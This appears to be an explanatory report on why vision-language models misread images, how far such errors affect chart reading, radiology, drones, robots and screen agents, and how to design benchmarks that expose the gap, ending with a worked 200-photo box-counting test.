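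Models' difficulty with details that are hard to put into words may also start in the encoder. Training on captions rewards an encoder for keeping what people mention, so it is least likely to keep the details that are hardest to describe. A model that fails to match two irregular outlines may have lost them in the encoder, before it began reasoning in words. Failures on shapes without names are therefore poor evidence for deciding whether the error arises in the encoder or in the later reasoning.

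An encoder normally produces the same vectors each time it processes the same picture, so when a model's answers to the same question vary, the variation arises in the language model. In Humanity's First Exam, the answers of small models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often varied, while GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, mostly repeated its errors on every try. Repeated errors may mean that the encoder never recorded a detail, but a strong expectation would also produce them.

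Nearly all the experiments that examine a model's internals or retrain its parts used open models released between 2023 and 2025. Outsiders can't freeze the encoder of GPT-6.2 Astra or train a classifier on its vectors, so they don't know whether its few remaining errors arise in the same place as the open models' errors. They can still change the question while keeping the picture the same. If the model reliably answers correctly under one wording, and a default answer couldn't produce that result, the encoder must have kept the detail.

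## Whether simple visual errors carry over to expert and practical work

A model that confuses two lines in a children's puzzle could make the same mistake on a wiring diagram or a chart. But the weakness could matter little in practice, because real work usually offers information beyond the image. The evidence that these errors carry over is strongest for tasks where the answer exists only in the image. It is weaker for long tasks that require planning and action, because models also fail those for many other reasons.

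### Puzzles split into seeing and reasoning

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of grid puzzles that AI companies cite as a measure of reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the position of a yellow cell determines how far a green shape turns. These puzzles are easy for people but were long hard for models.

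Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that the models were misreading the grids, so they split the task into two stages. In the perception stage, a model describes each image in words without seeing the others. In the reasoning stage, a model receives all the images with their descriptions and solves the puzzle.

Describing the images separately leaves all the comparing to the reasoning stage. A model that sees only one grid can report where the green shape is and which cell is yellow, but a model shown the grids both before and after a change could write "the green shape has turned by 90 degrees", which gives away much of the rule.

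The team tested this on three sets of puzzles similar to ARC's. Mini-ARC has smaller grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the model must decide whether a drawing fits a hidden concept, and in ACRE it must work out which objects make a board light up. The table shows the percentage solved when the same model did both stages.

| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1 | 20.1 |
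| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |

When GPT-4o wrote the ACRE descriptions and the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, the score rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93.0% GPT-4o scored alone. Most of the gap between the two models on ACRE therefore came from perception.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning, assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and traced about 80% of failures to perception. This method is biased toward perception, because a model that misread a grid might have missed the rule even if it had read the grid correctly. On a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions cut perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so the model solved only seven more puzzles. In about half of the cases where the descriptions corrected a misreading, the model then made a reasoning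 error.

The experiment shows that visual errors can lower the score on a test meant to measure reasoning, but not whether they do the same in expert work. Both models are also several generations old.

### Charts and scans

Reading charts is the closest practical counterpart to the simple tests, because it requires judging lengths, positions and colors. *EncQA* (2025) argues that if models can't make these judgments reliably, we should also be skeptical of their scores on chart benchmarks. Its questions can't be answered from the text printed on the charts or from general knowledge.

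*ChartMuseum* (2025) is evidence that simple visual errors carry over to practical work such as reading charts. People answered 93.0% of its questions correctly, 30 percentage points more than the best model. Models scored 35 to 55 points lower on questions that depend mainly on visual reading than on those that depend mainly on text, while people got 56 of 57 sampled visual questions right. *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that models did poorly when a chart showed its data through only one visual element, such as length or color. Adding a second element that shows the same data, which should make a chart easier to read, often made the models worse.

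A comparison across models seems to contradict this. *DatBench* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) correlated the scores of 26 small models on nine kinds of image question. Chart scores correlated at 0.90 with scores on general image questions, and grouped with mathematics rather than with spatial judgment or reading text in scenes. But if most questions in a chart test can be answered from printed labels, the score will mostly reflect reading and calculation. A model could then do well on such a test and still misjudge an unlabeled bar.

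In medicine, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes how a misreading can become a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the image showed a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. The model missed it and reported multiple cysts in both kidneys, although the kidneys looked normal. It then diagnosed polycystic kidney disease, which would have been reasonable if the cysts had existed.

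A model can miss a finding on a scan even when its internal vectors contain information about it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five open models on chest X-rays, 432 of which showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Two models detected none of the 432, while two others detected 38% and 67%. A simple classifier could find the pneumothorax in the first two models' internal vectors, even though the models answered "no". A test of whether they can see small details might therefore not have predicted the failure.

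### Drones and robots

Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly measured the link between simple perception and a practical task in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*. Their benchmark, MissionBench, has 120 simulated drone missions, such as reading a car's license plate or dropping a package next to a tent. A model receives the drone's camera images and chooses one movement at a time. On the 30 missions in the main test, the best of 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 34.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% for people using the same step-by-step controls.

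The team also showed each model the opening image of ten other missions and asked it to draw a box around the target. The score is the area where the model's box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Across the 22 models, this score had a correlation of 0.46 with mission progress, the share of the distance to the target that the drone covered. Box accuracy therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variance in progress (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

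The published scores give a correlation of 0.54 when success rate is used instead of progress, but this falls to 0.35 without the three most successful models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a box score of only 0.01 but completed 8.9% of its missions, the fifth-best result. Navaratnarajah and colleagues conclude that perception is necessary but unlikely to be the main bottleneck. GPT-5.4's most common failure was drifting around without closing in on the target.

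The link could be stronger than 0.46 suggests, because ten pictures give a noisy measure of perception. Noise lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

A test's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself on new questions. If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.46 would imply a true correlation of about 0.66. With only 22 models, the observed correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.74.

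Some of the near-zero box scores may come from the scoring program misreading the format of a model's coordinates, rather than from poor sight. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.02 on the boxes but gave the most accurate distances to the targets of any model, which would be difficult if it had not found them. A misread format could also explain how Gemini 2.5 Pro completed missions while apparently unable to locate anything.

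In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine open models into controllers for simulated robot arms by adding a small output network and training each model on recorded robot movements. A model's scores on general image questions predicted its success in one simulator but not in two others. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, did worst in the first simulator and best in one of the others.

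The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL on related visual skills before turning it into a controller. This raised its scores by about 20% for pointing at a location and about 15% for judging sizes and distances. None of the models given this kind of training controlled the robot better than the original.

The vision encoder still mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues froze it while training the controller, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL completed an average of 2.8 tasks in a row out of five, compared with 4.1 when the encoder was trained too. In a separate experiment, they first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict real robot movements. When this training included the encoder, the finished controller's success rate rose from 27.6% to 45.7%, even with the encoder frozen afterwards. When it changed only the language model, the rate was 28.0%. Robot control evidently depends on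 visual information that pointing and question-answering tests barely measure.

### Work on screens

Visual errors seem to cause only a minority of failures when models operate computers and phones. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributed 11.9% of failures to misidentifying or mislocating something on the screen, compared with 37% to missing knowledge or poor planning and 30.4% to stopping too early. In *ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone assistants for older adults, only two of one assistant's 63 failures came from visual errors or badly executed actions.

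The share of failures due to perception depends on the task and on how researchers define the categories. In one setting of *EgoUseBench* (2026), 90.2% of failures came from not matching a user's description or picture to the right item on a website. This matching requires both vision and language, but failing at it is much closer to a perceptual error than to a planning error.

Small mistakes on a screen can also often be undone. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters found the right screen element 66.9% of the time in a single-click test. At that rate, it would finish about 2% of ten-click tasks if no mistake could be undone (0.669¹⁰ ≈ 0.018). It completed 31.9% of the tasks in a related desktop benchmark. Many of those tasks presumably had easier targets or fewer clicks, but the model could also see that a click had gone wrong and try again.

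Perception will cause a larger share of failures as planning improves. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) used a separate planning program to choose the actions of simulated household robots. Planning was highly reliable when the program had an accurate description of the room, and the remaining errors came from the model's inaccurate descriptions.

### General ability as a confounder

Newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on two tests can rise together even if neither skill helps the other. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Across 45 models, scores on its tasks had an average correlation of 0.66. After the researchers controlled for each model's general ability, measured by its average score on the remaining tasks, the correlation was 0.09. The standard formula for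 such a partial correlation is:

partial correlation = (*r*ₐᵦ − *r*ₐ *r*ᵦ) / √((1 − *r*ₐ²)(1 − *r*ᵦ²))

Here *r*ₐᵦ is the correlation between tasks A and B, and *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are their correlations with general ability. If both tasks correlate at 0.8 with general ability and at 0.66 with each other, the partial correlation is (0.66 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.06. Their shared dependence on general ability then explains nearly all of the correlation between them. MissionBench's 0.46 is not corrected for general ability, so it could overstate the influence of perception as well as understate it.

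Performance on some practical tasks follows expert benchmarks more closely than simple visual tests. In *SO-Bench* (2025), models turn images into structured data, such as the fields of a database. Their results correlated strongly with MMMU scores, but not with scores on a test of finding described objects in photos. The accuracy of the extracted values correlated at about 0.5 with scores for reading text in images. These figures come from only a handful of models, but they make sense for a task that is largely reading and following instructions.

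### When other information hides the error

Expert work often gives a model more than one way to reach the answer. A patient's history may point to the diagnosis, as in the chest X-ray questions that models answer without the image. A chart may have the value printed next to the bar, and a spreadsheet may contain the figures behind it. If a model misreads a gauge 5% of the time and a written log is independently wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time, and a disagreement between them will usually reveal the error.

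A correct final answer can also hide a misreading. Kanade and Ganu took 150 pictures from IQ-style puzzles and paired each reasoning question with a simple question about the same picture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 41% of the reasoning questions right, but 29% of those correct answers contained perception errors. Similarly, *EVIDENT* (2026) found that software agents sometimes completed a task without finding the evidence that justified their choice. The gap between completing a task and finding that evidence was much larger when the task depended on icons, colors, layout or unstated requirements than when it depended on visible labels.

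A visual error carries through to the result when the picture is the only source and nobody reads it again, as can happen with an unlabeled chart, a scan without a patient history, or a drone photo of a damaged cable. Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second source. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way the symbols on eye charts pointed and found that they could be highly consistent and still wrong, with each model favoring particular directions. Agreement between different models is more informative only if they don't share the same bias.

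Doctors can't rely on a model's explanation to reveal these errors either. The two models that missed every collapsed lung wrote fluent explanations that listed the signs of the condition and described them as absent. A doctor who read only the explanation would have had no reason to check the X-ray.

### What a decisive study would compare

A decisive study would test each model with two questions about the same picture, one about a simple visual detail and a practical one that depends on that detail. It would compare how often the model fails the practical question when it misreads the detail and when it reads it correctly. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) comes close to this design. It tested 27 systems on videos, 200 of which also had simple perception questions.

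Suppose a model misreads the key detail in 20 of 100 charts, then gets the practical question wrong for 15 of those 20 (75%) and 16 of the other 80 (20%). The gap suggests that misreading causes some of the wrong answers, although charts that are hard to read may also be harder to reason about. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the practical question again with the correct reading supplied in words. If the 15 failures fell to 4, misreading would account for about 11 of the model's 31 failures. If they stayed at 15, the model would have failed those questions even with a correct reading.

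The study would also need versions of each picture with and without a second source, such as printed values, to measure how much the extra information hides visual errors. When comparing models, it would have to control for general ability, for example with a text-only test. It could also train a model on the simple skill alone and see whether its practical work improves. Existing training experiments have had mixed results. Pointing practice didn't help robot control, but Yao and colleagues found that one model also did better on chart questions after learning to crop and inspect screenshots.

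## How to design evaluations that show the gap

A model may score well on a visual test because it relies on general knowledge, because its answering habits happen to match the correct answers, or because the questions appeared in its training data. Vague questions may also make its score too low. Test designers can guard against each of these errors, but every safeguard makes the test more expensive, less realistic or harder for outsiders to check.

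### Scores with and without the images

The cheapest safeguard is to run every image benchmark with and without the images, and publish both scores beside the chance level. The second run needs no new questions and at most doubles the cost. Readers can then see how many points come from luck, from the text and from the images, which they can't see from the mirage score because it is a single ratio.

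A designer who wants to know how well a model can score from the text alone should keep the original prompt in the second run, because GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess. The prompt should also leave out the benchmark's name, which Asadi and colleagues included and which can raise accuracy by itself.

Evaluations should count refusals separately, because a model that declines to answer may still have been able to guess. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese licensing exams for medical professions, includes 121 questions whose answer options are pictures. With the images removed, Google's Gemma 4 31B left about 22% of these questions blank and declined to answer about 22% more.

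Questions whose answer options appear only in images are also a useful control. Without the images, a model can only guess, so any score above chance must come from using them. The models built specifically for medicine scored close to chance on these questions even with the images, which suggests that they weren't using the images at all.

Ahmed and colleagues use a more thorough design that asks each question four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and an image of a different kind. The model should point out the problem in the last three cases. Ten openly available models failed to do so 45% to 88% of the time, according to an automated judge that somewhat overestimates the failure rate. The design requires more runs, and the answers are harder to grade. Two people labeling the same answers disagreed on 46 of 140 cases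 with a wrong image of the same kind, but on only 13 of 140 with a black image.

### Removing the questions that text can answer

Publishing two scores leaves the text-answerable questions in the benchmark. B-Clean, the procedure that Asadi and colleagues propose, removes them in four steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and note which questions each one answers correctly.
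2. Remove every question that at least one model got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, then remove whatever else it can answer.
4. Run all the models with images on the questions that remain.

The team applied this to three models and three benchmarks, without the optional step. MedXpertQA-MM contains medical exam questions, and MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images. The table shows each model's accuracy with images, in percent, before and after cleaning.

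| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Cleaning removed 74% to 77% of the questions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. The swap on MedXpertQA-MM is probably noise, since the two models were less than half a point apart before cleaning and two points apart after it. On MMMU-Pro, however, GPT-5.1 lost an eight-point lead, so much of that lead had come from questions that at least one model could answer from text.

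B-Clean removes some questions only because a model guessed the right answer. If three models guessed at random among five options, the number in both medical sets, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. With ten options, the most that MMMU-Pro offers, at least one would be right on 27%. Yes/no questions are the worst case, because five guessing models would remove 97% of them. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five real models, it removed only 17.5% of the open-ended questions, which are nearly impossible to guess. B-Clean therefore works best on questions without answer options.

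The filter can also push a score below chance. GPT-5.1 got 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, where guessing would give 20%. The model had already answered every remaining question wrongly from the text alone, so it was wrong again whenever the image didn't change its answer. A cleaned score is therefore a poor measure of how much a model sees. Asadi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning, and every model added to the comparison shrinks the question set.

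*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes a more lenient rule, which removes a question only if a panel of open models averages at least two thirds of the available credit without the image. Together with a filter for questions that every model gets right, this rule removed 30.0% of 386,324 questions from 43 benchmarks. An occasional lucky guess no longer removes a question, but some questions that a more knowledgeable model could answer from the text alone will remain.

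### Pairs of images with different answers

Even after designers remove the questions that text-only models can answer, the remaining answers can follow a pattern. MMStar was filtered this way, but *NaturalBench* (2024) reports that the correct answer to MMStar's yes/no questions is "yes" three times as often as "no", which would help a model that tends to answer "yes". Designers can prevent this by asking the same question about two similar images for which the correct answers differ, and giving credit only if the model gets both right.

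The idea of pairing goes back to VQA, a dataset of questions about photos. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that "2" was the right answer to 39% of questions beginning "How many" in the dataset's first version. For each question, the team showed online workers 24 photos similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question about the new photo. A model that sees only the question gives both photos the same answer, so it must get at least one wrong. When the team tested models trained on the old dataset on the new one, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 41.4% for a question-only model and from 60.4% to 54.2% for the best model that used images.

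Pairs take a lot of work to make. The workers found no suitable photo for 22% of the questions. For example, they couldn't find one for "What color is the banana?" because nearly all the bananas in the photos were yellow. In about 9% of the finished pairs, both photos had the same answer.

Each item in *NaturalBench* has two images and two questions, chosen so that neither the image nor the question alone determines the answer. For example, the answer to the first question might be "yes" for the left image and "no" for the right one, and the reverse for the second question. The table shows the scores, in percent, for different ways of answering.

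| Who answers | Single answers | One question, both images | One image, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" to one question, "no" to the other | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |

Models that ignore the images get half of the single answers right but never get both images right for the same question. But a low score in the last column doesn't prove that a model ignores images, because four right answers are harder to get than one. If o3's errors were independent, it would get all four right 0.861⁴ = 55% of the time, which matches its actual score.

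The square of a model's single-answer score is a better baseline for detecting whether it repeats answers out of habit. o3 got both images right 73.4% of the time, close to its squared score of 74.1%, so it rarely repeated an answer out of habit. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, got both right 39.6% of the time, below its squared score of 47.5%, and often gave the same answer to both images.

*NaturalBench* also tested how GPT-4o would do without this habit. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers and adjusted the threshold so that its answers for the two images always differed. It then got both images right 94.0% of the time, up from 65.0%. Part of that rise is automatic, because guessing now succeeds half the time instead of a quarter. The rest suggests the model often had the information to tell the images apart but didn't use it when it answered about one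 image at a time.

Some designers instead choose images in which the expected answer is wrong. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) contains 4,500 questions about rare but real scenes that contradict a common expectation, such as that water flows downward. Reviewers reject a question if its wording hints at anything unusual. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) combines the two approaches by asking one question about several images, one of which has the expected answer. Such tests are good at detecting models that give the expected answer without relying on the image, but results on rare scenes poorly predict performance on ordinary photos.

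### One ability per question

A single average can hide different weaknesses, as it does on PerceptionBench, Lin and colleagues' test of ten visual abilities. The table gives two models' percentage scores on seven of these abilities, which Yao and colleagues reproduce from the leaderboard.

| Ability | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Locating things | 70.4 | 52.7 |
| Recognizing attributes | 60.9 | 61.8 |
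| Judging relations between things | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| Comparing | 56.1 | 61.7 |
| Counting | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| Telling similar things apart | 51.6 | 54.8 |
| Judging depth | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Average of the seven | 57.4 | 56.7 |

The averages are less than a point apart, but Claude Fable 5 scores almost 18 points higher on locating things. Someone choosing a model to click on buttons would care about little besides that difference. With about 300 questions per ability, a gap between two models is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the other differences in the table may be noise.

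A question that tests one ability should have no other source of difficulty. It should need no special knowledge and have a short answer that a person can reach in one step. Such questions are less realistic, since real tasks usually combine several abilities. *NaturalBench* keeps its questions natural and tags each with one to eight skills. The tags give a rough profile of a model's skills, but when a model fails a question with five tags, they don't show which skill was missing.

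A profile also needs enough questions in each row. Su and colleagues report scores for 21 abilities on HumanSightBench. In three of the smaller groups, every score is a multiple of 10%, which suggests each group has only ten questions. A model that gets nine of ten right could have a true accuracy from about 60% to 98%.

Human scores belong in the profile too, because a model's low score may only mean that the task is hard. *GestaltBench* (2026) uses 12 families of questions to test whether models can recognize a whole from its parts. The best model beat people on one family, 88% to 71%, and lost on another, 18% to 89%. Seven people took the test, so the human figures are rough. A single human average would still have hidden that people find one of these families much harder than the other.

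### Scores that an essential error can sink

Some tasks require several facts from the same picture. If a model reads everything on an invoice correctly except the total, the customer will pay the wrong amount, but an ordinary average over the fields still gives the model a high score.

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, use gated scoring to prevent this. They ask models to describe 1,038 detailed pictures in words. Each picture has a checklist with an average of about four essential facts and six details that models often get wrong, and a language model checks the description against it. The score for a picture is:

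score = *G* × (details right / all details)

The gate *G* is 1 if all the essential facts are right and 0 if any is wrong or missing. Suppose two models describe an invoice with four essential facts and six details.

| Description | Essential facts right | Details right | Ordinary average | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total, everything else right | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 90% | 0% |
| Essentials right, half of the details wrong | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 70% | 50% |

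Gating, which gives credit only when every essential fact is right, magnifies small error rates. A model that gets each essential fact right 95% of the time passes a gate of four facts only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, if its errors are independent. Wei and colleagues found that models got most individual facts right but passed the gate on far fewer pictures, and that the difference was smaller for stronger models.

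The table shows gated scores, in percent, for six of the 25 models. The screens are web pages, phone apps and dashboards.

| Model | Documents | Screens | Natural scenes | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite (ByteDance) | 73.6 | 59.1 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.6 | 54.1 | 78.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.2 | 54.8 | 68.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.2 | 62.6 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
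| GPT-5.5 | 43.1 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 7.0 | 23.9 | 12.6 |

No model scored above 62.6% on screens. Wei and colleagues conclude that almost all models do worst there, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did better on screens than on documents.

Models did most of the work of deciding which facts were essential. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and ByteDance, wrote and revised the reference descriptions, and people checked those on which the models agreed. The team discarded pictures on which the models disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest. Gemini 3 Pro then proposed the checklists. Models from Google and ByteDance lead the ranking, which may be because they are best at interpreting images or because the checklists favor what such models tend to mention.

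The ranking of five models matched their order on Vision Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Five models are too few to show that the two rankings generally agree, especially when the models range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

A gate also penalizes omissions. A model that read the invoice total correctly but didn't mention it gets zero, just like one that misread it. Asking directly for each essential fact would avoid this, but it would also show the model where to look. The gate gives no credit for partial success either, so it makes sense to publish the ordinary average next to the gated score.

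### Repeated tries and varied questions

Pass^k protects against a lucky try by requiring every try to be correct, and prompt families protect against a lucky wording. Both methods require more answers. Kelly and colleagues needed 3,264 per model to run Humanity's First Exam.

A designer with a fixed budget has to choose between more questions and more tries. For *n* questions with *k* tries each, the uncertainty of the average score follows from:

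variance = (variation between questions) / *n* + (variation between tries) / (*n* × *k*)

More tries shrink only the second term. If a model repeats its errors on every try, as GPT-6.2 Astra mostly does, that term is close to zero and extra tries hardly make the average more precise. You still need more than one try to find out whether the errors repeat. Two to four tries on many questions are usually a better use of the budget than 20 tries on a few.

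Variants of one question also provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions, because a model that fails one is somewhat more likely to fail the others. For the 12 best models on Google's exam, the correlation between variants of the same question was between 0.09 and 0.20. By the standard formula, 4 / (1 + 3 × correlation), four variants provide as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 unrelated questions.

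Some failures have nothing to do with the question. Of 5,823 failed tries on the exam, 3% were refusals and 2% hit the output length limit. These failures matter more when every try has to succeed. Claude Haiku 5.5 hit the length limit on 2.0% of its tries, but those tries affected 14.7% of the families. A report should count such failures separately and give the score with and without them.

### Private and renewed questions

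Public test questions end up on the web, where developers get training data, so Asadi and colleagues want benchmarks to be private or regularly updated. Kelly and colleagues published 28 of their 136 families, chosen to represent the different categories, and kept the other 108 private. The public questions show what the exam is like, while the ranking depends mostly on questions that developers can't easily study.

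If a model scores much higher on a benchmark's public questions than on its private ones, it may have trained on the public questions. But when the public set is small, this comparison detects only large leaks. For a model with 90% accuracy, the difference between its scores on 112 public and 432 private questions is uncertain by at least six percentage points either way.

A private test needs an independent audit, because outsiders can't find wrong reference answers in questions they can't see. The test also isn't fully private, since the tester must send the questions to the company that runs the model. A contract can forbid the company from keeping them, but the tester can't easily verify that it complies.

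Replacing the questions limits the damage if any leak. *NaturalBench* uses a method designed for this. Software finds pairs of photos whose captions the older models CLIP and BLIP-2 mix up, a language model writes questions that distinguish the photos, and two people check each answer. Applied to a second collection of photos, the method produced another 4,000 questions from 1,000 pairs. The procedure is cheap, but it favors pictures that confuse CLIP, so models built on a CLIP encoder may be at a disadvantage.

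A new test set may be harder or easier than the old one. To find out, the tester can run a few older models on both. If they score 80% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, a newer model that scores 75% on the new set does better than they do. The scores on the old set should come from its private part, because leaked questions could make the set look easier than it is.

### When an expert benchmark is the right tool

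Expert benchmarks are useful for testing whether a model can do a whole job that combines seeing, knowledge and reasoning. For example, a hospital choosing an assistant that will always receive the patient's history along with the scan should test it on both together, using histories that resemble its own. If the hospital tested only visual skills, it might pick an assistant that finds faint shadows but doesn't know what they mean.

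Expert benchmarks can still rank models of moderate ability well. Filtering hardly changed the order of models in Yuan and colleagues' audit of 18 benchmarks. Expert benchmarks become less useful when the leading models score within a point or two of each other, as on MMMU-Pro.

A factory that wants to read gauges from photos, however, needs a gauge-reading test, because a model can read gauges badly and still lose very few points on MMMU-Pro. The hospital might want both kinds of test, since some scans will arrive without a patient history.

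### A 200-photo counting test

Suppose a company wants a model to count boxes on warehouse shelves, usually between 3 and 12 at a time. The results below are invented, but a real test would need the same calculations.

The team takes 200 photos in 100 pairs. To make a pair, someone photographs a shelf, adds one box and photographs it again. Twenty pairs show 3 and 4 boxes, 20 show 5 and 6, and so on up to 11 and 12, so each number is the right answer for 20 photos. A model that always answers "seven" gets 10% of the photos right but never both photos in a pair. A model that can estimate the number of boxes but can't detect the extra one gets at most half of the photos right, and also never both in a pair. In half of the pairs, some boxes partly hide others, while in the rest all the boxes stand apart.

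The question is the same for every photo: "How many boxes are on the shelf? Count a box if you can see any part of it. Answer with one number." The second sentence matters because Su and colleagues found that many apparent visual errors in their trial round came from questions that didn't specify such rules. The team would also have to drop any photo with a completely hidden box, since nobody could count it.

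Three people count every photo independently, and the team drops or retakes a pair if their counts differ. The team doesn't use models to choose the photos, because the results would then depend on which models it used. Five other adults then take the finished test to provide a human score. At a minute per photo, the checks take ten hours and the human baseline takes about 17.

The model gets each photo four times, at full resolution, and the question once without a photo. A simple program can grade the resulting 1,000 answers because each is a number. Gated scoring would add nothing, since each question asks for only one fact.

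The table shows the results on the first try.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Photos right | 156 of 200 (78%) | 72–84% |
| Pairs with both photos right | 64 of 100 (64%) | 55–73% |
| Photos right, boxes apart | 92 of 100 (92%) | 86–98% |
| Photos right, boxes overlapping | 64 of 100 (64%) | 54–74% |

The confidence interval for the first row has to account for the pairing, because two photos of the same shelf are not independent. The model got both photos right in 64 pairs, one in 28 and neither in 8. Scoring these pairs as 1, 0.5 and 0 gives an average of 0.78 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. The standard error is 0.32 / √100 = 0.032, so the interval extends 1.96 × 0.032, or about 6 points, on either side of the average. Treating the 200 photos as independent would have made the interval slightly too narrow.

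This method fails for perfect scores, because the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width. Kelly and colleagues use the Wilson interval in such cases. For 136 successes out of 136, it runs from 97.3% to 100%.

Without photos, the model gets 21 of the 200 answers right, or 10.5%, about what guessing gives. The five adults get between 190 and 197. The model counts 140 photos correctly on all four tries, 32 on none and 28 on some, so most of its 44 first-try errors would survive a majority vote. The 28-point gap between separate and overlapping boxes has an interval of about 17 to 39 points. The company can therefore conclude that overlap is a real problem, and that photographing shelves from a second angle may help more than asking again.

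Suppose a second model gets 162 photos right. It succeeds on 20 photos where the first model fails, and fails on 14 where the first succeeds. The difference is three points, with an interval from about −3 to +9, so the test doesn't show which model counts better. Halving the width of that interval would take about 800 photos.

The team can publish 20 of the pairs and keep 80 private, then replace 20 of the private pairs every six months and run the old model on the new ones. The test is narrow because it covers only one kind of object, no more than 12 at a time, in carefully taken photos. If the warehouse later wants to count loose screws in a bin, it will need different photos but can keep the design.
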